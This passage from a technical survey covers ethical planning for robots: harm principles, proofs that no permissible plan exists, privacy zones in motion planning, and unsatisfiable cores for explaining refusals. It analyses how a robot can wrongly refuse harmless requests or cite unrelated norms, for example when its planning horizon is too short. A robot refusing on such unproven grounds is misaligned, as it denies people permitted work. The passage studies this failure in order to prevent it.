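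Permanent records would be too strict for some harms. A nursing robot that changes a dressing may briefly hurt the patient, and if "the patient has been in pain" counted as a permanent harm, the do-no-harm principle would forbid the treatment. The designer has to decide for each harm whether a later benefit can cancel it. Benninger suggests disallowing temporary avoidable harm, partly because people find the idea of such harm unintuitive and partly because the planner could then discard harmful partial plans immediately.

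Even with permanent records, do-no-harm differs from a constraint on every step because it allows harms that the robot could not have prevented by doing less. If a train is going to crash anyway, the robot may carry on with its work, whereas the constraint "the train never crashes" would leave it without a plan. Unlike do-no-harm, dont-disturb constraints allow a planner to repair harm that was there at the start and then bring it back, like the robot that watered the plant and dried it out again.

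### How the description changes the verdict

The footbridge model has a single fact for "the man is dead on the track". Suppose the designer splits it into "the man is on the track", which is neutral, and "the man is dead", which is bad. In the new model, his body would stop the trolley even if the push didn't kill him, so his death becomes a side effect and do-no-instrumental-harm permits the push, even though the act is the same. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and a program can't avoid it, because someone has to decide how to divide the situation into facts.

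The test for means also misses harms caused by outside events, because it deletes effects only from the robot's own actions. Suppose the side track loops back to the five people, and the trolley stops only because it hits the one man. Saving the five then depends on his death, but the plan still passes because he is killed by the trolley's movement, which is an outside event, and not by the robot's action of pulling the lever.

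Do-no-harm can also permit too much. Suppose a cat is certain to knock a vase off a shelf at three o'clock, and the robot breaks it at two. The vase would end up broken whichever actions the robot left out of its plan, so the principle permits the robot to break it. The simpler test of Krarup and colleagues catches this case because breaking the vase is an effect of the robot's action. However, their planning models have no outside events, so to catch the crate on the railway track, the designer would have to include the crash among the effects of putting down the crate.

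In one of Benninger's examples, do-no-harm attributes too much harm to the robot. A crate is on the track at the start. The robot plans to walk right twice and push a different crate onto its goal, and the train crashes. But if the robot skipped the first step, it would end up next to the crate on the track, push that one instead and save the train. The plan is therefore impermissible, although doing nothing is permissible and the train would crash then too.

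The planner missed this at first because each movement specified a starting square. Without the first step, "move right from square 2" was impossible, so the simulation skipped it and never reached the omission that saves the train. Benninger treated the approval as a mistake and rewrote the actions so that "move right" works from any square. The planner then found a five-step plan that clears the track. But the original approval was arguably correct on an ordinary understanding of doing no harm, since the robot had not put the crate there.

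Four of the principles depend only on whether each value is negative, which people can often agree on. The utilitarian principle and the last condition of double effect depend on the size of the values. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* that if an injury has a value of −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are as bad as a death, which few people would accept.

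The principle of double effect also adds up the values of all facts in the final state, including those unrelated to the plan. A plan that achieved some trivial good and killed one person as a side effect could pass if the model also listed ten bystanders who were alive. And because the goal must include something good, the principle forbids morally neutral errands such as fetching a cup, unless the designer assigns a positive value to the cup's arrival.

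In *Principles2Plan*, Zhong, Song and Pagnucco (2025) try to reduce the work of setting values by hand. A language model drafts rules from a general principle such as privacy and explains each one. A person edits the rules and rates the importance of their ethical features from 1 to 5, and the language model then converts them into code for a planner. In an earlier evaluation, the underlying method produced usable code 82.2% of the time. The person also has to review the code, although Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the intended experts are unlikely to know the planning language. The finished rules assign costs to actions, so the planner can still choose a bad action if the goal requires it, and a robot that has to refuse such a goal would need a separate test.

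### Values that cover the whole course of a plan

With temporal logic, a planner can judge more than the final state without adding permanent records. In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) write a robot's values as temporal formulas and rank them strictly. They also place the person's request in this ranking and call its position the robot's degree of morality.

One example is a hospital robot that delivers blood and finds someone in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which is annoying anywhere and dangerous near the operating theatre. The robot ranks never doing anything dangerous above never annoying anyone. If the delivery ranks below both, the robot asks the person to move. If the delivery is urgent, it ranks above avoiding annoyance but still below avoiding danger, so the robot uses the horn, but never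 near the theatre.

If the delivery is ranked last, this method can produce a refusal, because when every plan that reaches the goal breaks a value, the best plan leaves the goal unachieved. But in the washroom, the robot might still make the noise. Making a noise and then stopping satisfies the same values as doing nothing, unless the designer adds a value against disturbing people needlessly.

Comparing two finished plans takes polynomial time, because the program only has to evaluate each formula on each plan and doesn't have to work out what the robot caused. Deciding whether a better plan exists, or whether any plan satisfies all the values, is PSPACE-complete.

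*Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023) extends the method to several agents. In its example, a childcare robot hands out toys to two children, Adam and Beth. Each child should end up with at least one toy, nobody should ever take a toy from someone else, and the children should end up with equal numbers. The ban on taking toys applies at every step and the other two values apply to the outcome, but the same formal language can express both kinds. With two toys, the robot can satisfy all three values. With only one, it gives the toy to one of the children if having a toy matters most, and keeps it if equality matters most.

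The children can also move toys, so the robot can't predict the result of its plan. Comparing worst cases doesn't help, because Adam could block every move the robot makes while Beth takes whatever she likes. The paper therefore considers blame. An agent is actively to blame if its plan violates a value whatever the others do, and passively to blame if, given what the others did, it could have upheld the value by acting differently. The robot is to blame for breaking the property rule if it takes a toy, but not if it never takes one, even if Beth does.

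*Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) adds the condition that the agent must have known that its actions would or could contribute to the outcome. In the paper's example, a self-driving car approaches a junction without knowing whether another car has already crossed. If both move at once, they collide, and the self-driving car could have foreseen this. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) gives algorithms for several such kinds of responsibility and illustrates them with a robot that looks after a plant.

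### Uncertain outcomes

The six principles assume that every action has a known result. Kolker and colleagues drop this assumption in the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla without permission. If he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each of the two hours before his next delivery. If he takes the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only he dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. With a value of −10 for each death, taking the insulin has an expected value of −5, compared with −8.4 for waiting both hours. The do-no-harm principle gives no single answer, because taking the insulin may or may not harm Carla.

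Their planner judges a decision in hindsight, under each possible outcome. An outcome gives grounds for regret if it violates a moral theory and another choice would have made that violation less likely. The planner prefers the decision with the lowest probability of such regret. For example, a company might research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives, or make beauty products instead. If the research fails, the company has no grounds for regret, because making beauty products would not have made saving lives more likely. The planner can also apply several moral theories at once, such as one that counts deaths and one that forbids theft.

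Comparing each option with what would otherwise have happened can also give a robot an inconsistent ranking. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe three treatments for tuberculosis. On a popular definition of harm based on such comparisons, treatment B is less harmful than A, and C is less harmful than B, but C is more harmful than A. A doctor who kept switching to the less harmful treatment would never settle on one. Do-no-harm for plans avoids this problem because it only passes or fails each plan. A designer who wanted to find the least harmful of several plans would need a different measure. Sawant and Stensrud recommend expected utility, which always gives a consistent order but depends on the size of the utilities assigned to outcomes.

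## Proving that no permissible plan exists

If a planner finds no permissible plan, that does not prove that the goal requires breaking a norm. The planner may have searched only short plans or run out of time.

### A horizon that is too short

Suppose the robot is in the corridor, where no norm applies, and a person tells it to "report occupants". This time the planner may use only two steps. The robot must report by the second step, so it must take the picture in the first. But it can't take a picture before it has made a noise. The constraints contradict one another, so the solver finds no plan. With one more step, the solver would return the usual plan.

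A robot that treated the two-step result as final would refuse a harmless request. With the same short horizon, the robot could be correct to refuse in the washroom but do so for the wrong reason. The two-step formula there contains two contradictions, one from the lack of time for the noise and one from the privacy norm, and the solver may return either.

Dantam and colleagues avoid this mistake because their planner keeps lengthening the horizon until it finds a plan. They prove that if a plan exists, the probability of finding one approaches 1 as planning time increases, but this guarantee doesn't cover goals that have no plan. Given the washroom command, their planner would search forever. Jackson and colleagues' planner did return an answer for that command, so it must have stopped at some horizon. Its answer justified a refusal only if that horizon was long enough to fit a permissible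 plan, had one existed.

### How long is long enough

For the washroom command, it is enough to check plans of up to three steps. Each of the three actions makes one fact true, and nothing makes that fact false again, so repeating an action has no effect. Removing the repeats from any plan therefore leaves a working plan of at most three steps. If no plan of up to three steps keeps the norm, no plan of any length does.

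Most tasks are less simple. For example, a robot that collects cups from several rooms may drive along the same corridor many times. Counting states gives a bound that works for every task. If a plan passes through the same state twice, the robot can skip the steps in between and still reach the goal. The shortest plan therefore visits each state at most once, so in a problem with n states it has at most n − 1 steps.

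This bound is usually far too high to be useful. The washroom problem has four true-or-false facts, which give 16 states and a bound of 15 steps, although three steps would be enough. The kitchen with the pizza has 600 states, so the bound is 599 steps for a task that takes eight. With 100 true-or-false facts, the bound is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Eriksson and Helmert (2020), in *Certified Unsolvability for SAT Planning with Property Directed Reachability*, point out that planners of this type can reach the bound only on very simple tasks, where listing the reachable states one by one would be much faster. Tighter bounds exist, but they seldom make these planners competitive at proving that a task has no plan.

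Norms make the choice of horizon harder. In one of Benninger's Sokoban puzzles, the shortest plan had 5 steps and the shortest permissible plan had 22. A planner with a horizon of 20 would have found the harmful plan and missed the permissible one, so the robot would have refused a goal it could achieve without harm.

The argument for skipping steps can also fail when a norm concerns the order of events. Suppose a robot must announce itself after entering a room, and the planner keeps no record of announcements. The state is then the same before and after the announcement, so the robot could skip it under that argument. As with the borrowed cup, the planner must record an extra fact, and each such fact doubles the number of states.

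### A set of states with no way out

A planner can avoid horizons altogether by finding a set of states that the robot can't leave. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2018), in *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*, use such a set as a certificate, meaning a proof that a separate program can check. A set S proves that a task has no plan if it meets three conditions:

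- S contains the initial state.
- S contains no goal state.
- Every action that the robot can take in a state in S leads to another state in S.

The robot starts inside S, a set of states that contains no goal state, and can never leave it, so it never reaches the goal. In Sokoban, for example, if a box is against an outer wall, the player can push it along the wall but can never get behind it to push it away. If the box's target is away from that wall, the set of all states with the box against the wall serves as S, which proves that the puzzle has no solution.

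For the washroom command, let S be the set of states in which the robot is in the washroom, has taken no picture and has reported nothing. S contains the initial state but no goal state, because the goal is to have reported. Making a noise keeps the robot in S, the norm rules out taking a picture, and reporting requires a picture. So no permissible plan of any length exists.

In the corridor, the corresponding set fails the third condition, because the robot can make a noise and then take a picture. If the goal doesn't say which room to report on, the set also fails for a robot in the washroom that can drive, because it can leave and report on the corridor. If the goal and the facts name the room, S can consist of all states in which the robot has neither a picture of the washroom nor a report on it. Driving then never takes the robot out of S. This short description works for a building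 of any size, although the number of states in S grows with each added room.

Every task without a plan has a certificate of this kind, because the set of all states that the robot can reach from the start always meets the three conditions. The difficulty is describing this set compactly. A plan is usually short, and anyone can check it by following its steps, but Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) note in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that a certificate of unsolvability can be exponentially long in the worst case.

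Wang and Abdulaziz deal with plans whose actions take time and can overlap. They convert each problem into another formalism that already has a practical method for producing certificates. A certificate for the converted problem is useful only if the conversion is correct, so they also verify the conversion.

A certificate cannot show that the norm was written correctly. A planner could produce a valid certificate for refusing the goal of waiting for the plumber after photographing the corridor, because the norm as written permits no plan that achieves it.

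### Working backwards from the goal

One way to find such a set is property-directed reachability, a method from hardware verification that *Property Directed Reachability for Automated Planning* (Suda, 2014) adapted to planning. The method builds a series of layers. Layer 0 contains the goal states, and layer i contains every state from which the robot could reach the goal in at most i steps, possibly along with some other states.

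At first, every layer above 0 contains all states. In each round, the planner tries to build a path from the initial state down through the layers. It uses a solver to check whether a single action leads from the current state into the next layer down. If none does, the planner identifies the reason and removes all states with the same problem from the current layer. Each check covers only one step, so the formulas don't grow with the length of the plan.

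For the washroom command, the layers become:

| Layer | States that it contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | the robot has reported |
| 1 | the robot has reported or has a picture |
| 2 | the robot has reported, has a picture or is outside the washroom |
| 3 | the same as layer 2 |

In the first round, the planner finds that the robot can't report directly from its initial state because it has no picture. The planner therefore restricts layer 1 to states with a report or a picture. In the second round, it finds that no action leads from the initial state into layer 1, because the norm forbids taking a picture in the washroom. It then removes from layer 2 every state where the robot is in the washroom with neither a picture nor a report.

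The planner then checks whether it can remove the same states from layer 3. It can, because no permitted action leads from any of them into layer 2. Layers 2 and 3 are now identical, so allowing any number of further steps adds no states from which the robot could reach the goal. The initial state is outside both layers, so no permissible plan exists. The states the planner removed are exactly the set S from the previous section.

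The planner could have attributed the failure in the second round to the missing noise instead of the norm, and would then have needed a third round to reach the same conclusion. In the corridor, the missing noise is the only possible reason for the failure, and the planner finds the plan in the third round.

The method always finishes in theory, but with n true-or-false facts it may need up to 2ⁿ rounds. Eriksson and Helmert tested it on 704 tasks that have no plan, with a 30-minute limit for each. It proved 388 unsolvable, including 164 of the 170 tasks about planetary rovers but none of the 20 sliding-tile puzzles. When they had the planner produce certificates as well, it produced 384, and a separate program verified 382. An earlier planner that Eriksson and colleagues tested had more trouble producing certificates. In one configuration, it found 212 tasks unsolvable but could certify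 only 136.

A planner can find a permissible plan, prove that none exists, or reach the time limit without doing either. In the third case, the robot may still decline the task, but it has no basis for telling the person that the task requires breaking a norm.

### Solving the problem again without the norms

When a planner proves that no permissible plan exists, the cause may be a norm or something else, such as a broken camera. To find out which, the planner can remove the norms and solve the problem again.

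Removing constraints can only add plans, because any plan that keeps the norms is still a plan without them. With three possible answers to each problem, the results combine as follows:

| With the norms | Without the norms | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| plan found | not needed | the robot can accept the goal |
| proved that there is no plan | plan found | norms block the goal |
| proved that there is no plan | proved that there is no plan | the goal is physically impossible |
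| proved that there is no plan | undecided | the robot can't achieve the goal permissibly, but the norms may not be the reason |
| undecided | plan found | the goal is physically possible, and a permissible plan may exist |
| undecided | proved that there is no plan | the goal is physically impossible |
| undecided | undecided | nothing is settled |

The washroom command belongs in the second row when the camera is working, because the planner finds the usual three-step plan again once it removes the privacy norm. Asking a robot without arms to bring a cup belongs in the third row. The short Sokoban horizon would give the result in the fifth row, where a robot could easily blame a norm by mistake.

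The comparison works only if the norms are separate constraints, because the planner can't remove a norm that a programmer has written as an action's precondition. If the comparison shows that the norms block the goal, the robot must still rule out a dilemma, like the one at the fire exit, before it refuses.

The second search also produces a plan that breaks a norm, and the robot must not carry out that plan. If DIARC's goal manager used the same interface for both searches, this plan would replace the proof as the result that other components can consult. It would be safer for the second search to return only whether a plan exists.

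If the camera is broken and the robot is in the washroom, both searches fail and the table classifies the goal as physically impossible, which is correct but leaves out the privacy norm. If the robot mentions only the camera, the person may have it repaired and repeat the command, only to be refused again because of the norm. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) describes earlier research on "excuses", which are changes to the initial state or the model that would make an unsolvable problem solvable. Here the excuse would have two parts, a working camera and the removal of the norm. The planner could find the second part by restoring the camera in its model and searching again with the norm in place.

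A single search could also answer both questions if each action that breaks a norm has a cost of 1 and every other action has a cost of 0. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) extends certificates to the claim that a plan has the lowest possible total cost. If that cost is 1 or more, the plan shows that the goal is physically possible, and the certificate shows that every plan breaks a norm.

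### Privacy zones as obstacles

The usual motion planners sample possible positions at random and connect those with a clear path between them. They may miss a narrow gap, so failing to find a route doesn't prove that there is none. When motion planning fails for an action, Dantam and colleagues' planner therefore only sets the action aside and tries it again later with more time.

Li, Siva and colleagues, in *Failure Explanation in Privacy-Sensitive Contexts*, use a motion planner that can also prove that no route exists. Their work follows on from the washroom test and shares several of its authors. The norm now is that a robot must not enter the zone around a person where it might overhear a private conversation or see a medical procedure. The size of the zone depends on the place. The planner adds these zones to the physical obstacles:

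C_obs = C_phys ∪ PR₁ ∪ … ∪ PRₙ

where C_phys is the space that walls and objects block, and PRᵢ is the privacy zone of person i. Any route that avoids C_obs is both physically possible and permissible.

The planner runs two processes at once. One samples positions and looks for a route. The other uses the same samples to look for a proof that there is none, in four steps:

1. It divides the free positions into those that it can connect to the goal and those that it can't.
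2. It trains a classifier, a program that learns a boundary between the two groups.
3. It turns the boundary into a closed polygon.
4. It checks that every edge of the polygon lies entirely inside obstacles or privacy zones.

If the polygon passes the check and separates the start from the goal, every route must cross it, and every crossing point is blocked or forbidden. The positions on the robot's side of the polygon therefore serve the same purpose as the set S in task planning. The learned boundary may be wrong, but the final check prevents a wrong boundary from being accepted as a proof. *Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs* (Li and Dantam, 2024) describes the underlying method as "asymptotically complete", which means that it returns a route or a proof given enough time, but doesn't guarantee an answer by any particular deadline.

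### The 450 trials

Li and colleagues tested the system on a simulated Clearpath Husky in a building with a closet, two offices, a hallway and a common area. The robot started in the common area and received one of three commands: go to the closet, go to office 1 or go to office 2. In each trial, they placed a group of two or three people at random in office 1, the hallway or the common area. They ran 50 trials for each combination of command and location, for a total of 450.

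| Where the people were | Zone radius | Trials | No permissible route | Mean time to prove this | Mean time to find a route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 1.5 m | 150 | 6 | 4.71 s | 0.06 s |
| Common area | 1.25 m | 150 | 0 | – | 0.06 s |
| Hallway | 1.0 m | 150 | 19 | 0.66 s | 0.08 s |
| All | – | 450 | 25 | 1.63 s | 0.07 s |

Every trial produced either a route or a polygon. The hallway had the smallest zones but the most blocked routes, so the building's layout mattered more than the zones' radius.

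Proving that no route existed took about 23 times as long as finding one, on average. The times for the six blocked cases in the office varied widely, with a standard deviation of 9.93 seconds, about twice the mean. This implies that at least one case took more than 20 seconds, a delay that a person waiting for an answer would notice, but most of the proofs must have been much faster.

The robot could reach all three rooms when nobody was there, so the people's presence caused all 25 failures. This comparison is close to the test without norms, but it removes the people along with their zones. Three people standing in a narrow hallway might physically block a robot even if they didn't mind it coming close. To isolate the effect of privacy, the planner would have to remove the zones but keep the people's bodies as obstacles.

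The people in the simulated experiment stood still. Li and colleagues suggest that constant replanning would let the robot proceed if a blocked route became clear. Replanning would help less if someone stepped into a clear route after the robot had set off, because the robot might violate that person's privacy before it could refuse.

Li and colleagues also chose the shape and size of the zones themselves, and they say further studies are needed to set them properly. The zones look permissive, because the robot's microphone can detect voices up to 5 metres away but the largest zone has a radius of 1.5 metres. The robot could therefore follow an approved route and still pick up a private conversation. Larger zones would protect people better but block more routes.

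The method requires the start and the goal to be outside every obstacle, so it may also not apply when the person giving the command has a zone. If the speaker has a zone of 1.25 metres and stands a metre from the robot, the robot starts inside a forbidden area. The speaker has presumably accepted the robot's presence, so the system needs a way to waive the speaker's zone and keep everyone else's.

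### From floor plans to robot arms

A polygon is enough for a robot that moves across a floor, because its position has two dimensions. For an arm, each joint adds a dimension, and the proof is a closed surface in that higher-dimensional space. *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* describes how the learned-boundary method advanced from four joints to five, and Li and Dantam reached six by running the slowest steps on graphics processors, which made the method about a hundred times faster. Showing that an arm cannot reach its goal without breaking a norm against reaching across someone's plate would require a proof of this kind. Like the polygon method, it accounts only for the shapes of the robot and the obstacles, and ignores limits on speed and acceleration.

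In *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning*, Rath, Jindal and Thomas (2026) trace the boundaries of the obstacles directly, so their program can also list the obstacles that separate the start from the goal, which the learned surface doesn't identify. The program took seconds for arms with four joints and less than four minutes for arms with five. They tested it only with physical obstacles, but if some obstacles were privacy zones, the list would show whose zones were in the way. The program's proofs depend on the resolution of the tracing. A coarse setting is faster but can miss a narrow passage, and a robot might then refuse a task it could do.

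To prove that no permissible plan exists, a robot with both a task planner and a motion planner needs a proof from each. Suppose the task planner rules out every plan that goes through the hallway because the motion planner found no route there. If the motion planner proved that no permissible route exists, the task planner can use that result in its own proof. If the motion planner only ran out of time, the problem remains undecided, even if the task planner's reasoning is otherwise complete. Li and colleagues leave combining the two planners to future work.

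## Finding which norm blocks the goal

Re-solving a problem without its norms shows whether norms block the goal, but a robot with twenty norms still has to identify which one. The usual tool is an unsatisfiable core, a set of contradictory constraints like the one the washroom planner returned. A core is minimal if dropping any one constraint removes the contradiction.

### The core of the washroom command

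A program can find a minimal core by testing constraints one at a time. It removes a constraint and runs the solver on the rest. If the rest still contradict one another, the program discards the constraint. Otherwise, it puts the constraint back. After one pass through the list, the remaining constraints form a minimal core.

For the washroom command over three steps, the pass goes as follows:

| Constraint | The rest without it | Result |
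|---|---|---|
| At the start, the robot has made no noise | contradictory | drop |
| Only making a noise changes that | contradictory | drop |
| Taking a picture requires an earlier noise | contradictory | drop |
| At the start, the robot has no picture | contradictory | drop |
| Only taking a picture changes that | contradictory | drop |
| The robot takes at most one action at a time | contradictory | drop |
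| Each action has its listed effect | contradictory | drop |
| At the start, the robot is in the washroom | satisfiable | keep |
| No action changes the robot's location | satisfiable | keep |
| The robot never has a picture while in the washroom (the norm) | satisfiable | keep |
| Reporting requires a picture | satisfiable | keep |
| At the start, the robot has reported nothing | satisfiable | keep |
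| Only reporting changes that | satisfiable | keep |
| By the end, the robot has reported (the goal) | satisfiable | keep |

The noise can be left out because the norm would rule out a picture in the washroom even if the robot could take one silently. The seven constraints that remain are the norm, the location, the need for a picture, the goal and some bookkeeping. Every core of this problem contains all seven, because removing any one of them from the full list of fourteen makes a plan possible. Without the need for a picture, for example, the robot could report without taking one.

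The core doesn't include the act of taking a picture, because the norm as written covers only the record of a picture. Jackson and colleagues treat any actions that appear in a core alongside a norm as the cause of the failure, but the only such action here is the report, which no norm forbids. If the norm applied to the act itself, the core would also include the fourth and fifth constraints in the table, and the robot could name the right action.

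### What solvers return

Jackson and colleagues describe their core as the minimal set of clauses that makes the plan infeasible. They cite Microsoft's Z3 solver, which does not minimise its cores by default. Guthmann, Strichman and Trostanetski, in *Minimal unsatisfiable core extraction for SMT*, found that no publicly available solver of this type guaranteed a minimal core. Mitchener (2019), in *Add note about minimized unsat cores to C API docs*, added a warning about the default to Z3's documentation, noting that two settings switch minimisation on and that it takes more computation. Jackson and colleagues don't mention changing these settings or minimising the core afterwards.

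The core reported for the washroom is minimal, but a solver could also have returned all fourteen constraints, since the full list is contradictory too. The extra constraints do little harm when there is only one norm, but with twenty, a core that isn't minimal could include norms unrelated to the failure, and the robot would cite them as reasons for refusing.

Even a minimal core can include the noise if the program tests the solver's clauses separately. The formula contains a copy of the norm for every state, and the solver can rule out an early report either with one of these copies or, as with the short horizon, because there is too little time for the noise. In the second case, the noise becomes a necessary part of that core. The table avoids this by treating the norm as one constraint for the whole plan. Guthmann and colleagues call the resulting core group-minimal.

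A minimal core is not necessarily the smallest one. Technion's *HaifaHSmtMuc (HSmtMuc)*, the page for a program that extracts minimal cores using Z3, uses "minimum" only for a core of the smallest possible size, and the program is guaranteed only to find minimal ones. A robot could therefore give a long explanation when a shorter one exists.

Dropping constraints one at a time works with any planner that can prove a task has no plan. With twenty norms, this means twenty more planning problems. If the planner runs out of time on one of them, the program should keep the norm it dropped for that problem. The remaining constraints still contradict one another, but the set may not be minimal.

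### More than one reason

If the camera is also broken, the goal has two independent obstacles and the constraints have two minimal cores. Both cores contain the goal, the need for a picture and the constraints that track reports. One also includes the privacy norm and the robot's location, while the other includes the broken camera and the fact that the robot has no picture yet.

Which core the program finds depends on the order of its tests. If it tries removing the norm first, the broken camera still prevents a plan, so the program permanently discards the norm. The robot then says "I cannot" when it should also say "I should not". If the program tries removing the broken camera first, it discards the camera and keeps the norm. A designer who cares most about norms can have the program test the physical constraints first, but the robot will still give only one of the two reasons.

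To give both, the program has to find every minimal core. Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, do this for goals that compete for a limited resource. In their example, a truck has too little fuel to deliver all three of its packages. If the user asks why it doesn't deliver the first, the answer is that delivering it would mean leaving out at least one of the others. Their program starts with the whole set of goals and uses a planner to check whether it is achievable. If not, the program checks every set with one goal fewer, and repeats this for each set that is still unachievable. A set is a minimal conflict if it is unachievable but becomes achievable when any one of its goals is removed.

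The method also covers properties of the plan, such as never using a certain road, so a designer could express the norm as never taking a picture in the washroom. With a working camera, the program would find one conflict, between the report and the norm. If the camera is broken, the report is unachievable by itself, so it is the only minimal conflict and the explanation leaves out the norm. To prevent this, the designer has to make the broken camera a constraint that the program can also remove. That is difficult in DIARC, which deletes "take-picture" when the camera software stops and leaves no constraint to name.

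Finding every conflict can require running the planner on every subset of the goals. Eifler and colleagues tested the method in 45 benchmark domains and compared it with a standard planner that searched for the lowest-cost plan for all the goals. When plans could cost at most a quarter of the lowest known cost, their best configuration solved at least as many tasks as the standard planner in 37 domains. When the limit was three quarters, it did so in only 16. Most tasks had few conflicts, but one had 3,060. Eifler's follow-up, *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, introduces much faster algorithms and extends the method to properties in linear temporal logic, which would cover a norm such as returning a borrowed cup before leaving.

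*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) pairs conflicts with corrections. A minimal correction set is a set of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable, with no goal removed unnecessarily. Each correction set contains at least one member of every conflict. In the paper's example, a parent can't both cook dinner and take the children to a match. This is a single conflict with two members, so the parent can correct it by giving up either the dinner or the match. But the washroom with the broken camera has two separate conflicts, so neither repairing the camera nor lifting the norm would be enough by itself.

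Fouilhé and colleagues tested a larger version of the parent's afternoon with 131 participants. Its 19 goals had 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections, too many to read out. One group received answers from fixed templates, and the other could talk to a language model that selected and summarised the conflicts. Their average scores were similar, at 20.5 and 20.8 out of 27, but the group with the language model rated its explanations as more helpful. The study did not measure whether the summaries were correct. This matters for norms because a summary that mentions only the camera leaves the user unaware of the other conflicts, which is the problem that finding every conflict was meant to solve.

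Explanations of blocked routes have the same weakness. Li and colleagues show the person a map with a polygon that separates the robot from its destination. Any privacy zones the polygon crosses may be why the robot failed. But if two people stand at different points in a hallway and each one's zone blocks it, the polygon needs to cross only one of the zones. The map would then show only one of the people as a possible cause, and the robot would still be stuck if that person moved away. Li and colleagues leave spoken explanations based on the polygon to future work.

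### Tracing a core to the person's instructions

A core consists of logical formulas, which mean little to someone who gave an order in English. *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) presents a system that translates English instructions into logic and identifies which of them conflict. *Provably correct reactive control from natural language* (Lignos, Raman and colleagues) describes an extended version. As the system translates, it records which sentence each formula came from. When it finds a core, it uses these records to show the person the sentences responsible.

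One of their examples resembles the washroom case. A person tells a hospital robot not to use its camera in any restricted area, to avoid the lounge, to start in the central hallway and to keep its camera on at all times. The restricted areas are all the rooms except the lounge, the closet and the kitchen. The camera rule obviously conflicts with the order to keep the camera on, but the core also includes the other two instructions. Without the ban on the lounge, the robot could move straight there and switch on its camera on the way. If it started in the closet, it could stay there with the camera on. The core also narrows the camera rule to three stretches of hallway, so the person doesn't have to read about the patients' rooms.

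The system handles some conflicts that depend on what other people do. "Follow me" and "avoid the kitchen" are compatible until the person walks into the kitchen. A core would miss this conflict if it were found by assuming that everyone else behaves in the most convenient way. Lignos and colleagues therefore let the user play the robot in a small game where the surroundings change in ways meant to make it fail. Whenever an instruction rules out a move, the program explains why.

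They demonstrate the explanations with examples like these. Their user study instead tested how well the system understood commands, and it understood 526 of 559. The study therefore provides no evidence that people correct conflicting instructions more easily with a core than without one.

### The smallest change that would help

In *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010) explain a failure by describing a small change that would have made the task possible. In their example, a household robot in the living room is told to tidy the kitchen table, but the kitchen door is locked. Its excuse is that it could tidy the table if the door were unlocked.

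An excuse may change the initial facts or add objects, such as a spare key. It may not drop the goal or alter any fact that could directly make the goal true, since "I could do it if the table were already tidy" doesn't explain why the robot can't tidy the table. An excuse is acceptable if no smaller part of the change would be enough to make the goal achievable. It is good if no other excuse accounts for it. A locked door is a poor excuse if the robot could unlock it with the right key, because the missing key accounts for the door being locked. The good excuse with the lowest cost is called perfect.

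To find excuses, the program gives the planner extra actions that change facts and can be used only before the first ordinary action. Each has a higher cost than a whole ordinary plan, so a planner that minimises cost uses as few as possible. Göbelbecker and colleagues tested this on delivery, rover and storage problems after deleting necessary facts from them. A fast planner that doesn't guarantee the lowest cost found most of the excuses within seconds, but some storage problems took over ten minutes, and it found no answer to the largest within half an hour.

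The method gives a poor answer for the washroom. If the goal doesn't name a room, the excuse is that the robot could report if it were somewhere else, which doesn't help someone who wants to know who is in the washroom. If both the goal and the norm name the washroom, the method finds no excuse, because no change to the initial facts would let the robot take the picture. The designer could instead represent the norm as a fact the planner can change, such as "privacy applies here". The robot would then say that it could report if privacy didn't apply, which names the norm but presents it as an obstacle to remove.

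### A subgoal out of reach

People tend to break a task into subgoals, and Sreedharan and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't You Do That HAL?*, use this to explain a failure. A person who expects a task to be possible presumably has a simpler picture of it than the robot does. Their program represents this picture as a version of the planning problem with some facts left out, so that a plan exists. It then works in three steps:

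1. It finds the least costly set of missing facts that makes the task impossible when the program puts them back.
2. It lists subgoals that every plan in a simpler version, where plans still exist, has to achieve.
3. It goes through these subgoals in order and finds the first that the robot can't achieve once the program has restored the facts.

In one example, a planetary rover has to collect a rock sample, and the mission controller's map doesn't show that the ground on the way is too rough. The explanation tells her about the rough ground and that the rover therefore can't reach the sample. For the washroom, the simpler version could leave out the privacy norm. Every plan then includes a noise, a picture and a report, and the picture is the first of these to become impossible when the norm is restored. The robot could give its reasons in order, which a core does not do, by saying that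 it may not take pictures in a washroom and so can't get the one it needs for the report.

If the camera is also broken, the norm and the broken camera each make the task impossible on their own. The program looks for the explanation with the lowest penalty, so it would again leave one of them out.

Sreedharan and colleagues asked people to choose between explanations of a failed delivery plan. Of 60 valid responses, 75.4% favoured an explanation that included the unreachable subgoal over one that only showed how an example plan failed. The average time to produce an explanation ranged from 8 seconds for stacking blocks to about 34 minutes for rovers with too little energy. The slower cases would be impractical in conversation.

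More recent research extends the idea to hybrid systems, where a robot's choices interact with continuously changing quantities such as battery charge. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) looks for waypoints, regions that every valid plan must pass through, and uses them to divide an impossible task into smaller ones. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still describes explaining unsolvable planning problems as largely open and understudied, much as Sreedharan and colleagues did seven years earlier. It also notes that no method can decide for every hybrid problem whether a plan exists. If a robot's norms depend on exact times or distances, it may therefore be able to explain only why no plan up to a certain length works.

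### What a core leaves out

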